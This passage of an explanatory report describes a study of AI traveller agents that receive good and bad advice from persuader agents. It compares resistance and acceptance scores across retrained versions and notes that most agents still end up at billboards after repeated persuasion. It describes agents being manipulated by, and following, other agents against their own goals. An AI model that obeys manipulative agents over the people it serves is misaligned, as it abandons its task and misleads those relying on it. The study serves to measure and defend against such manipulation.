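The original travellers scored very high on resistance, but the middle column shows that they ignored nearly everybody. Retraining hardly changed their resistance, but it made them somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. Neither resistance nor acceptance alone can show this improvement, because an agent can get perfect resistance by never listening and perfect acceptance by always listening. The agent that never came to trust its teammates in the paid-verification experiment had a similar problem.

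Whether a receiver should listen at all depends on how the harm from bad advice compares with the benefit from good advice. The eighth version followed 16.9% of the good advice and 6.1% of the bad. If good and bad advice are equally common, listening is worthwhile as long as the harm from following a piece of bad advice is less than about 2.8 times the benefit from following a piece of good advice. For the original travellers, the limit was about 1.8.

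Both scores cover only the next move, so they leave out slower forms of persuasion. Travellers rejected more than 90% of the bad suggestions, but many still passed a billboard at some point on their trip, 76% of them before retraining and 71% in the eighth version. That difference of eight travellers out of 150 could easily be chance. In the tenth version, the share that reached their destination rose from 46% to 57%, but 76% still passed a billboard.

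Sinha and colleagues also found that 84.6% of the travellers who first rejected a bad suggestion later ended up at a billboard. The researchers attribute this to repeated persuasion. Some of it may be coincidence, since a traveller who wanders for longer passes both more persuaders and more places where a billboard might be. A comparison with journeys in a city without persuaders would show how many of the visits the persuaders caused.
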